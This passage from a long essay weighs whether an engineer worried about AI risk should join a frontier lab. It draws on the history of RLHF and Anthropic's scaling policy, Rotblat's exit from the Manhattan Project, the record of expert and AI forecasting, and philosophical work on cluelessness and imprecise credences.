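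Christiano is also confident that somebody else would have used RLHF eventually. He points to John Schulman, who worked on reinforcement learning anyway and whose team, Christiano believes, built ChatGPT. The critic finds this example unconvincing because Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided the work if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercialisation. A team with no connection to Christiano's circle would be better evidence, but in early 2023 the critic knew of no such team at another capabilities lab. RLHF has since become standard, but labs adopted it after seeing ChatGPT succeed, so its spread doesn't show what they would have done otherwise.

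Another commenter argued that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work did little good as well as little harm, and that otherwise he is responsible for the acceleration. Christiano answered that doing something sooner, and in a different way, still matters. He is right, but that applies to the harm as well as the benefit, so a defender of RLHF can't assume that its safety benefits depended entirely on his work while its commercial effects would have happened anyway.

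Christiano thinks safety researchers deserve more serious criticism for helping to train language models than for their work on RLHF. The job Ruth has been offered is much closer to training language models.

### Anthropic's founding

In 2021 Amodei founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI employees. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), he left because he wanted to build a more trusted model. Matuschak's *Anthropic AI* quotes a press report that the split followed disagreements over OpenAI's direction after it took Microsoft's money. Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that AI might matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions, and that the company wasn't confident this would go well.

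Anthropic included capabilities work in its goals when it announced in May 2021 that it would make the research advances needed for "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and then deploy them for people's benefit. Outsiders expected something more specific. A commenter on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* recalled an employee saying that the company wanted to be near the front, so that its safety research would stay relevant, but not at the very front, where it would intensify the race. The commenter already doubted this in 2023, because the first Claude seemed better than anything then available to the public, and feared that OpenAI and Anthropic were speeding each other up.

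By 2026 Anthropic was at the frontier of AI capabilities. People still disagree about whether this broke a promise, since the expectation that the company would stay slightly behind came largely from private conversations. But anyone who joined in 2022 because of that expectation relied on a forecast that turned out to be wrong.

Anthropic's founding added a strong competitor, and Amazon and Google put billions of dollars into it. But its counterfactual effect depends on what the founders would have done instead. If they had stayed at OpenAI, there might have been one fewer frontier lab, and OpenAI would have kept their research skill and their concern about safety. If they had left without founding Anthropic, some might have joined Google or started several smaller companies. Some of the money would have gone into AI anyway.

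### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's founders also hoped to change how other labs behaved. In September 2023 the company published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. If a model could help someone make biological weapons, for instance, Anthropic would need better protection against misuse and theft. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as saying that it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fell behind.

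In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) compared the results with what it had hoped for:

| What Anthropic hoped the policy would do | What it says happened |
|---|---|
| Force its own staff to build safeguards in time | Largely worked. It activated the stricter safeguards in May 2025 |
| Encourage rivals to adopt similar policies | Worked. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so within months, and governments later drew on these policies |
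| Create agreement about when models become dangerous | Mostly failed, because tests couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold |
| Get governments to help with the hardest safeguards | Has largely failed so far, because governments moved slowly |

This is the company's assessment of itself, but it includes real failures. The third concerns quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge. Anthropic's models now pass most of them, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that a more powerful model is available before they finish.

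The spread of similar policies is the best evidence that a safety-minded lab can influence its rivals. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* also describes these frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted theirs after Anthropic did, but this doesn't prove that Anthropic was the reason, since governments were pressing all three to explain how they would handle dangerous models.

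Version 3.0 of the policy, published with this assessment, dropped the pledge to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer stops while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace. The company now promises to delay development if it has a significant lead and can't yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its closest competitors can make such a case and it can't match them. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks best, according to its history of the policy (2026).

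Holden Karnofsky, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. He accepts that people could easily have got the impression that the company was binding itself to keep the policy. A critic replying to another copy of his post says employees actively encouraged this impression by telling the critic to hold Anthropic to the policy as an explicit commitment. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word.

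Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about superintelligence, said that he had never believed in the policy and that events had proved him right again. One reader of Mowshowitz's post asked whether anyone could find an earlier statement in which Yudkowsky called the policy empty. It is fair to ask for such evidence from anyone who claims to have predicted an outcome, including the optimists.

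The pledge was a poor predictor of what Anthropic would do. The company abandoned it in February, then chose to delay its next model in November. An employee who had relied on the pledge would have been too optimistic, but it would also have been wrong to conclude in February that Anthropic would never slow down.

### Physicists and the German bomb

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had been working in Britain, joined the Manhattan Project in early 1944. He feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. *Leaving Manhatten Project* (Miller, 2005) quotes him recalling that he thought the Allies could prevent a German attack only by having a bomb too and threatening to retaliate. He never imagined that they should use it, even against Germany.

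Rotblat was wrong about the danger of a German bomb and about the purpose of the Manhattan Project. In an extract published as *Rotblat Account*, he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, the project's head, said its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. By the end of that year it was clear that the Germans had abandoned their own bomb project. Rotblat asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

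Documents from the time show that the project's leaders didn't share the purpose that had persuaded Rotblat to join, though he had no easy way to know this. *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002) cites the minutes of a May 1943 meeting where officials discussed using the first bomb against a Japanese fleet. They preferred a Japanese target partly because the Germans would learn more from a bomb that failed to explode. In March 1945 Groves recorded that he and a senior official agreed that Germany's defeat would end the race but not the need to continue.

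Most of Rotblat's colleagues stayed. He said the most common reason among those with moral doubts was scientific curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Richard Feynman, another physicist on the project, later said that in the rush he forgot to think about why he had joined.

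Some scientists who stayed on the Manhattan Project predicted well but couldn't influence what happened. In June 1945, a group in Chicago led by James Franck warned that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and make international control of nuclear weapons harder. They proposed first demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place. Four days after their director forwarded the report, a panel of more senior scientists advised direct military use. The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

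Knowing the outcome doesn't settle what would have happened otherwise. An official American survey concluded in 1946 that Japan would probably have surrendered by November 1945 even without the atomic bombs, a Soviet attack or an invasion, but historians still argue about this. Germany never built a bomb, but that doesn't show Rotblat was unreasonable to fear one, because a precaution can be reasonable even if the danger never arrives.

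### The doubts about Rotblat's story

Rotblat's departure is the most famous example of a scientist quitting on principle, but he didn't tell the story publicly until *Leaving the bomb project* (1985). He warns there that he has left out personal matters and that they weren't unimportant.

Wellerstein (2012), in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, reports biographer Andrew Brown's more complicated account of why Rotblat left the project. Rotblat's wife was stuck in occupied Poland, and he had refused to take British or American citizenship. In late 1944, a dispute over French scientists gave the head of the British team a reason to remove everyone who wasn't British. Brown argues that the project pushed Rotblat out, and notes that Rotblat went on teaching nuclear physics to people who would work on Britain's own atomic programme.

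Stan Norris, who wrote a biography of Groves, replied to Wellerstein that Rotblat stayed for about eight months after Groves's remark shocked him. In a 1998 interview, Rotblat said he had realised soon after arriving that the Germans were unlikely to build a bomb in time, but he kept working because he couldn't rule out that they would find a shortcut. He resigned once he learned that they had given up, so that news is a more likely reason for his leaving than Groves's remark. This doesn't prove that his principles were insincere, and Wellerstein doesn't doubt them.

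Rotblat's departure had no obvious effect on the bomb, which the project tested less than seven months later, but it greatly changed the rest of his life. He moved into medical physics, campaigned against nuclear weapons and helped to found the Pugwash Conferences, which brought together scientists worried about them. Several other Pugwash members had stayed on the project until 1945, so he might have done all of this even if he had stayed too.

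### How far the cases apply to an ordinary job

People in all four cases predicted what they could build much better than they predicted the behaviour of investors, rivals, generals and governments. OpenAI became a leading lab, RLHF worked, Anthropic built its safeguards, and the bomb exploded. This is a problem for Ruth, who can predict fairly well whether she will make training faster but needs to know how others will respond.

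Famous cases don't show that good intentions usually backfire, because cases become famous when something dramatic happens. Suppose 1,000 worried people take jobs at labs, and 980 of them make little difference, ten do a lot of good and ten do a lot of harm. If journalists write about eight of the harmful cases and two of the good ones, readers will think that most such jobs end badly. Journalists also rarely write about harm that someone at a lab prevented.

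The three AI cases also overlap too much to count as separate evidence. Amodei managed Christiano's work on RLHF before he founded Anthropic, and Schulman co-founded OpenAI before his team worked on ChatGPT. A small group of people with similar beliefs about AI made many of these decisions.

Founders also have far more influence than employees. One commenter on Christiano's post imagines two people who start an important company together that neither would have started alone. Each then has a counterfactual effect as large as the whole company's. A later employee almost never has that much effect, because the company would have existed anyway. Even Christiano, who led an important project when the field was much smaller, puts his effect at a few days over four years, or roughly one day a year. The earlier estimate for Ruth was 16 minutes to 4 hours a year.

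These stories hardly mention the people who most resemble Ruth. Christiano mentions that applying RLHF to language models required significant new infrastructure for training at scale, but he doesn't say who built it.

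## Why are the effects so hard to forecast?

To judge the lab job by its results, Ruth has to forecast every link between her work and the arrival of AGI, and how good or bad it would be for AGI to arrive earlier. She is unsure about each of these forecasts, and her uncertainty grows when she combines them.

### How errors compound

Suppose Ruth estimates her effect by multiplying five numbers: how much work she gets done, what share of it nobody else would have done, how much that work speeds up her lab, how much the lab's progress advances the field, and how many lives are saved for each day the technology arrives sooner. Each estimate could be too high or too low by up to a factor of three.

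If all five errors go the same way, the product could be wrong by a factor of 3^5, or 243. Usually some will be too high and others too low. Errors in a product add up on a logarithmic scale, and five independent errors typically add up to √5 times one of them, not five times. The product is then uncertain by a factor of

3^√5 ≈ 12

An estimate of 100 lives saved could mean anything from about 9 to about 1,200.

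Ruth's errors probably aren't independent. If she overrates her own ability, she will overestimate both how much she gets done and how little her replacement would do. If each pair of errors had a correlation of 0.5, the factor would rise from 12 to about 70. Studying one link more closely wouldn't help much. Even if she learned one of the five numbers exactly, the factor would fall only from 12 to 9, assuming the other errors were independent.

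### Why an uncertain sign is worse than an uncertain size

If Ruth knew that the job would save lives, being wrong by a factor of 12 about how many might not matter. Saving 9 people and saving 1,200 are both better than saving nobody, although the number would matter when she compared the lab with the evaluator. A mistake about whether the job saves lives or leads to deaths is worse, because it turns a reason to take the job into a reason to refuse it.

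Let *p* be the chance that the job saves 100 lives, and suppose that otherwise it costs 100. On average it saves

100 × *p* − 100 × (1 − *p*) = 100 × (2*p* − 1)

The job saves ten lives on average if *p* is 55% but leads to ten more deaths if *p* is 45%, so an error of ten percentage points is enough to reverse the answer. In the extreme case, which philosophers call cluelessness, Ruth would have no adequate grounds for saying whether *p* was above or below 50%.

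It is hard to know whether the job's net effect would be good or bad, partly because the net effect is the difference between the good and the harm it would do. Expert 4 in the 80,000 Hours survey thought the two were similar in size. Suppose Ruth's best guess is that the harm is 20% larger, and she is 90% confident that each estimate is within a factor of 3 of the truth. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is still a 42% chance that the good is larger.

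She may also have missed something that would change her mind. Losing time to prepare makes speed look bad, but the risk of a sudden jump after a pause makes it look good. Then she notices that her turning down a job wouldn't pause anything, so speed looks bad again. Helping a careful lab stay ahead could reverse the answer once more, unless rivals copy her methods. Nobody knows how many such considerations remain. If there are three, and each has a 30% chance of reversing the verdict, her present verdict has this chance of being right:

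(1 + 0.4³) / 2 ≈ 53%

That is barely better than chance. The 30% is invented, but the calculation shows how quickly a few missing considerations can undermine an argument that seems sound.

### Rivals react, and so does the employer

The effects are hard to forecast partly because labs and governments respond to one another. Suppose Ruth's lab brings AGI forward by one day. If its rivals hurry to catch up and add another half day, AGI arrives a day and a half earlier. If the lab's new model instead alarms legislators into passing rules that delay the field by two days, AGI arrives a day later than it otherwise would have. One engineer will almost never provoke either response alone, but by making a model slightly better she slightly changes the chance of each. These reactions could therefore enlarge, shrink or reverse her average effect.

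Ruth's job may change too. A pretraining engineer might move to building AI research assistants, which could speed up the field far more, or to protecting model weights. Anthropic reassigned more than 100 people to safety and security when it delayed its next model. If there is a 25% chance each year that Ruth's main work changes in a way she didn't foresee, the chance that it does so within three years is

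1 − 0.75³ ≈ 58%

She could refuse a new assignment or resign, but she can't work out today what all those assignments would be.

### Rare successes and missing feedback

A few people may account for most of the progress, which makes it hard to learn from ordinary careers. In the earlier imagined field of 1,000 researchers, 20 people each did 30 times the average amount of work, and everyone else did about 0.4 times the average. Somebody who watched ten colleagues chosen at random would have an 82% chance of seeing none of the 20, and would then estimate the average at about 0.4. If the ten included one of the 20, the estimate would be about 3.4, so hardly anyone would arrive at the true average of 1.

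Ruth wouldn't find out afterwards whether her forecast was right, either. She can train a small model with and without her change to see which runs faster, but nobody can rerun the history of AI without her. Christiano and his critic knew that ChatGPT had been a huge success and still disagreed about how many weeks closer it had brought AGI. Even when AGI arrives, they won't know when it would have arrived without ChatGPT. So an engineer could spend ten years at a lab without getting any better at judging her effect on the world.

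### How well experts see years ahead

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent years collecting forecasts from political experts and checking them. He found that the experts struggled to beat well-informed people from other fields, or simple rules such as assuming that past rates of change would continue. People often exaggerate this finding, citing his work as proof that experts do no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts.

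Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reports how accurate experts were in Tetlock's first large project. Their probabilities differed from what happened by about 15 percentage points on average for events one or two years away, and by about 16 points for events that were mostly three to five years away. The forecasts accounted for roughly 16% of the variation in outcomes over the shorter period and 13% over the longer one. Accuracy was therefore poor even over the shorter period, and only slightly worse over the longer one. If Ruth thought the job had a 55% chance of doing good, an error of 15 points could reverse her verdict.

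Some people do better. In Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project, most questions concerned the next one to six months. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary participants were no better than chance at saying whether an event was more likely than not. Superforecasters, the people with the best records in earlier tournaments, did substantially better than chance and were about as accurate at 375 days as at 125. That is encouraging for forecasts about a year ahead, but AGI may be much further away.

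There is a little evidence on longer periods. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) checked predictions made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. There were 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both sets of forecasters estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or other groups would openly acquire nuclear weapons, and those in 1997 also considered 40 possible changes to national borders.

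Tetlock and colleagues used the Brier score, the square of the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Specialists in nuclear weapons averaged 0.034, clearly better than the other participants' 0.057. But specialists in border disputes had no advantage, scoring 0.097 against 0.092 for everyone else. Errors about borders also grew with time two and a half times as fast as errors about nuclear weapons.

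These scores are less impressive than they look, because most of the events never happened. Someone who always predicted that no new country would declare nuclear weapons within 25 years would have scored 0.12. The study had few participants, who spent about a minute on each country, and it partly attributes the successes to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". The nuclear specialists also thought nuclear war less likely than the other participants did, so they would have lost their lead on that question if one had broken out before 2022.

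Another finding was that people who gave an event at least a 10% chance of happening within five years usually raised that chance too little when they considered 10 or 25 years. Ruth could similarly accept that her job might change in any one year but underestimate the chance that it changes within three.

Muehlhauser's main finding in his review for Open Philanthropy was that past forecasts over ten years or more don't teach us much. Many were too vague to check. In 1964, for example, forecasters predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without defining "reliable". Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities and often had little incentive to be accurate, and their forecasts were seldom compared with those from a simple method.

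He commissioned a new study of at least 400 old forecasts, but its grading also had problems. For example, a 1975 forecast described the antennas that would be in use for space communication in 1985. The graders recorded it as wrong by 13 years because the antennas already existed in 1972.

This shortage of evidence doesn't prove that long-range forecasting is impossible. A commenter on a forum copy of *How feasible is long-range forecasting?* objected that the general question makes little sense, because the answer is obviously yes for some things and no for others. In 1980, forecasters expected a world population of 6.35 billion in 2000, close to the actual figure of about 6.1 billion. They could start from the people already alive, who would make up most of the population in 2000. Ruth has nothing comparable to work from, because no one has ever seen AGI arrive.

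### The record on AI

Forecasts about AI have been fairly accurate on technical progress a year ahead and less accurate on its consequences. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports results from 421 people, most of them junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress.

| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
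| Score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixes to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Score on Cybench, a set of tasks from hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Share of Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

People who expected AI to be transformative soon still underestimated its revenue by nearly half and overestimated public concern threefold. Ajeya Cotra, who came third, writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts were somewhat too high on the technical tests and much too low on revenue. For Ruth, investment and public concern matter at least as much as test scores, because they affect how much money rivals can raise and whether governments act.

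Longer-term forecasts have also missed some technical progress. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists took part in a tournament on threats to humanity. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a rule that extended the current trend. Their accuracy was also almost unrelated to how dangerous they thought AI would be in the long run.

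The forecasts in an older survey look better. In 2016, AI researchers estimated when machines would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed their answers after ChatGPT's release and found them about right overall, though it warned that grading them was hard and subjective.

The Forecasting Research Institute also surveys a panel of AI experts. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a round held between 20 April and 11 May. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI: a commercial system that outperforms a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the valuable tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would be by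 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

Those dates are decades apart, yet they understate the uncertainty because the experts also disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty.

One of the panel's forecasts for the end of 2026 nearly came true within weeks. METR measures the longest software task that a model can complete 80% of the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. That figure was 1.5 hours when the round opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the round had closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

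People also revise their dates for AGI both earlier and later. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI system moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 in one year, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. By February 2026, the median on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* had moved later, to April 2033.

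The median forecast on Metaculus's question about a weaker kind of general AI moved from October 2027 to December 2026, while the number of forecasters rose only from 1,523 to 1,554. It is sensible to revise a forecast when new evidence appears, but if a crowd's date can move by 25 years in one year, a candidate shouldn't build a career plan around this year's date.

### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes how AI might develop from 2025 to 2027. Lifland, one of its authors, explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that adding detail makes a scenario less likely to come true but gives people specific claims to examine.

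AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The figure depends on how the predictions are combined, and a simple average gives 75%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the scenario's $18 billion. The group also judged that most of its descriptive predictions were on pace, though it was grading its own predictions.

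One of the wrong predictions matters more for Ruth than the overall pace. The scenario put its leading lab three to nine months ahead of its competitors, but the group now estimates the gap between the top American labs at two months or less. A closer race makes Ruth's effect on who leads more important and leaves the leader less time to pause. Someone could therefore predict the speed of AI correctly and still misjudge the value of a day.

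The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved later during 2025 and then earlier again. According to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, AI 2027's lead author, moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a lab would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The project's next update moved the dates slightly earlier still.

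More evidence may not make such forecasts more certain. The AI Futures Project notes that if progress looks slower than expected, the possible dates spread over more years and the forecasters can become less confident. Ruth might wait a year for a clearer picture and find that the range of dates had widened.

### Does Ruth need to forecast AGI at all?

A good objection to all this is that Ruth could estimate that she would bring AGI forward by an hour without knowing whether it will arrive in 2030 or 2050. Similarly, a cyclist who leaves home five minutes early will arrive about five minutes early, even if she doesn't know how long the ride will take. The earlier estimate of 16 minutes to 4 hours for a year of Ruth's work didn't depend on a date.

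The objection is right that the difference Ruth makes to when AGI arrives can be easier to estimate than the arrival date itself. Whatever makes AGI arrive early or late would mostly do so whether or not she took the job, so it largely cancels out when we compare the two cases. A fixed launch date or a long wait for new chips could erase an hour saved by Ruth's work, or turn it into more than an hour, but these effects may roughly average out.

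Differences can be hard to measure even in the present. *AI 2027* overestimated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025. The AI Futures Project, which wrote it, lowered that estimate after a METR trial found that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down. It still describes itself as very uncertain about the current speed-up.

The objection also covers only *d*, the amount of acceleration. The cyclist knows she will be five minutes early, but whether that is good depends on what she finds there. Ruth has the same problem with *v*, the value of each day.

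On the earlier figures, an hour of earlier arrival saves about 7,000 people if AGI would prevent nearly all deaths. Now imagine two worlds that differ in how well labs and governments use their time:

| | They use the time well | They waste most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in extinction risk from a year of preparation | 2 percentage points | 0.2 percentage points |
| Average deaths from losing an hour of preparation | about 18,000 | about 1,800 |
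| Net effect of AGI arriving an hour earlier | about 11,000 more deaths | about 5,000 fewer deaths |

On these numbers, bringing AGI forward does harm on average if the chance that people use the time well is above about one in three. Even if Ruth knew exactly how much she would change the date, she might not know whether she was helping. She would also need to forecast whether governments will pass useful laws, whether the labs will keep to an agreement, and whether safety researchers will find methods that work. These are much more like the questions about politics and public reaction that forecasters have found hard than like predicting next year's test scores.

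### What she can predict

Ruth can forecast her own work over the next year reasonably well. She knows from eight years with large clusters how quickly she learns a new system and what kinds of faults she is good at finding. Her prospective manager can tell her what the team needs fixed, and former members can tell her whether new engineers usually manage it. She will probably make training faster, and she and her manager could measure by how much within months.

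A lab's plans for the next few months are also fairly informative, because the lab has usually already bought the chips, assigned the staff and set a date for the next training run. Ruth can ask which safeguards the lab intends to finish before that run, and could check the answer during her first year.

Labs' forecasts about technology deserve more caution than their plans, because a lab can't simply decide when AGI will exist. Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives one researcher's estimate of the chance of that as about 6%. Plans also become less reliable over longer periods. Anthropic's pledge to pause lasted less than two and a half years, and the median forecasts of both Metaculus and the expert panel put AGI further away than that.

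## How can one decide when the sign of the effect is unknown?

Ruth can forecast how much faster she would make training, but not whether that would make the world better. Philosophers call the extreme form of this problem cluelessness, and their debate about it began with acts much less important than joining an AI lab.

### Lenman's argument

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued against consequentialism, the view that only an act's consequences make it right or wrong. An act has consequences until the end of time, and we can foresee only a tiny part of them. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) illustrates this with the story of Johann Kühberger, who said he had saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube.

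Smaller acts can matter just as much. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves considers someone who helps an old lady across the road. Both of them delay other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and the delay changes which sperm fertilises the egg. Different people are born, and they and their descendants do different things for thousands of years.

These effects almost certainly don't all cancel out. Suppose there are 10,000 of them, each equally likely to do one unit of good or one unit of harm. Their total will typically be about 100 units away from zero, while the help with the road was worth perhaps one unit. So the chance that helping turns out for the best is only about 50%.

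Lenman concluded that consequentialism can't guide us. Greaves points out that the problem is wider, because any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight.

### Why random unknowns drop out

Greaves accepts that we can't know which act will turn out better, but thinks we can still choose sensibly by expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Helping the old lady might lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but not helping her might lead to an equally bad one, and we have no reason to think either more likely. These possibilities change the expected value of each choice by the same amount, so they don't affect which is higher. Ruth can likewise ignore the fact that working in San Francisco rather than Berkeley would put her on different trains and change who is born.

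This reply relies on the principle of indifference, which is that we should give two possibilities equal probability if our evidence favours neither. Lenman rejects the principle, and in its general form it leads to contradictions. Suppose somebody is about to take a book from a shelf you have never seen. If you divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red", the chance of red is a half, but if you divide them into ten named colours, it is a tenth. Greaves thinks these contradictions show only that the principle needs limits. We all use it for a coin we know nothing about, and statistical analyses of medical trials usually start from a similar assumption.

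Other philosophers have defended consequentialism. Mason (2004), in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, doesn't think anyone can prove the principle, but argues that giving it up would mean giving up practical reasoning. Burch-Brown (2014), in *Clues for Consequentialists*, argues on statistical grounds that even if we can't predict the results of a single act, we have good reason to believe that some patterns of action tend to turn out better than others. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, compares Lenman's argument to general scepticism about knowledge, and thinks it should trouble consequentialists no more than scepticism troubles people who believe in a world outside their minds.

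### Why reasons on both sides don't

Greaves calls the old lady's case simple cluelessness. Complex cluelessness arises when three things are true of a choice between two acts:

- We have some reason to think that the less foreseeable effects of one act would tend to be substantially better.
- We also have some reason to think that those of the other act would.
- It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

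Her main example is a donation to a charity that hands out mosquito nets against malaria. The nets save children's lives, which affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Unlike the two stories about the dictator, these arguments aren't symmetrical, so we can't assume they balance.

Ruth's choice is like the choice about the nets. An earlier AGI would leave less time to make it safe but would bring cures sooner. She can't turn one of these arguments into the other by swapping "take the job" and "turn it down". The principle of indifference doesn't help, because the probabilities it gives depend on how she divides the possibilities. The chance that earlier is worse is a half if she divides them into "earlier is better" and "earlier is worse", but a third if she splits "better" into "better because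 of medicine" and "better because a careful lab leads".

The distinction between simple and complex cases is in dispute. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that it fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. Greaves raises a doubt in the other direction, because her three conditions also hold when people choose a degree, a job or whether to have children, and most people manage to decide. She thinks something would be wrong with a person who was paralysed by every such choice. Either people who worry about doing good are too easily paralysed, or the three conditions don't capture what troubles them.

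### Twelve hundred lives, for better or worse

Suppose that a job brings AGI forward by 0.000015 years. That is about 8 minutes, the low estimate for one year's work from earlier. Suppose also that a whole year of acceleration would be as bad as adding one percentage point to the risk that all 8 billion people die, or else as good as removing one. As before, a percentage point of that risk is worth 80 million lives, so the stake is

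0.000015 × 80 million = 1,200 lives

The job either saves 1,200 people on average or costs 1,200. If *h* is the credence, or degree of belief, that acceleration is harmful, the expected number of lives saved is

1,200 × (1 − *h*) − 1,200 × *h* = 1,200 × (1 − 2*h*)

This is +240 if *h* is 40%, zero if it is 50%, and −240 if it is 60%.

A precise credence is a single number. Somebody whose credence in harm is 45% expects the job to save 120 lives, and so has a reason to take it. An imprecise credence is a range, which suits evidence too weak to support one number. If Ruth's credence in harm runs from 40 to 60%, the expected value runs from +240 to −240 lives. She can't average this range to zero, because she has no grounds for saying how likely each number in it is. She also estimates her own effect at 16 minutes or more, rather than 8, which would at least double these figures but leave the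 sign unknown.

Being clueless about which option is better is different from thinking that both are equally good. The donkey in an old philosophical story has two equally good options, identical piles of hay, and starves because it can't choose between them. It should pick one, and a single extra straw in either pile would give it a reason to prefer that pile.

Even a much larger added benefit might not tell Ruth whether to take the job. Mogensen cites a 2018 estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that saving a young child with mosquito nets costs about $4,500. If the lab's higher pay let Ruth give away an extra $100,000, she could save about 22 children. If her credence in harm were exactly 50%, the timing effect would be zero and the 22 lives would favour the job. Across her range of credences, however, the total runs from +262 to −218 lives, so the donation doesn't settle the decision.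 This calculation also leaves out Greaves's doubts about the nets, which apply to the 22 lives too.

### What an imprecise credence permits

Philosophers disagree about how to act on a range of probabilities. Mogensen defends the maximality rule, under which an act is permissible unless some alternative has a higher expected value at every probability in the range. The lab job looks better at 40% and worse at 60%, so under this rule Ruth may take it or turn it down.

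A much stricter rule permits an act only if no alternative does better on any probability in the range. Under that rule, both of Ruth's options would be wrong. Greaves thinks neither rule explains why such choices feel so uncomfortable, because both give the two options the same status, and people who know that can just pick one. She finds more promising the view that there is no definite fact about whether either option is permissible. This may describe Ruth's discomfort well, but it won't help her decide whether to take the role.

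A more cautious rule is to choose the option with the highest worst-case expected value. If turning the job down counts as zero, taking it has a worst case of −240, so Ruth should decline. But a current employee could count staying as zero and give quitting a range from −240 to +240. Under the same rule, the employee should stay. Mogensen also objects that rationality can't require people to act as though the most pessimistic estimate were true.

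His own rule, maximality, has a flaw that the philosopher Adam Elga showed with two bets. Suppose your credence in some event runs from 30 to 70%. One bet pays $15 if the event doesn't happen and loses $10 if it does. The other pays $15 if it happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. Each bet has an expected value between −$2.50 and $7.50, so the rule lets you refuse each one, even though taking both would guarantee a $5 gain. The rule could similarly let Ruth move from the evaluator to the lab and back again without learning anything, losing time and money on each move.

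In a 2021 paper in *The Philosophical Quarterly*, Mogensen argues from cluelessness that a donor who cares only about doing the most good need not prefer mosquito nets to a charity that grants wishes to sick children, at about $7,500 a wish. Almost anything we do might slightly change the risk of human extinction, and if future people count, tiny changes in that risk outweigh everything else. He admits that he can't prove a reasonable person's credences must be spread widely enough to support this conclusion, and appeals to intuition.

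Ruth's figures change in the same way. Mogensen quotes Nick Bostrom's estimate that cutting extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. In the example, eight minutes of acceleration changes the risk by 15 millionths of a point, which puts 1.5 billion lives at stake. With a credence of 40 to 60%, the expected value would range from +300 million to −300 million lives, and any donation she could make would be negligible by comparison.

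### Possibilities nobody has thought of

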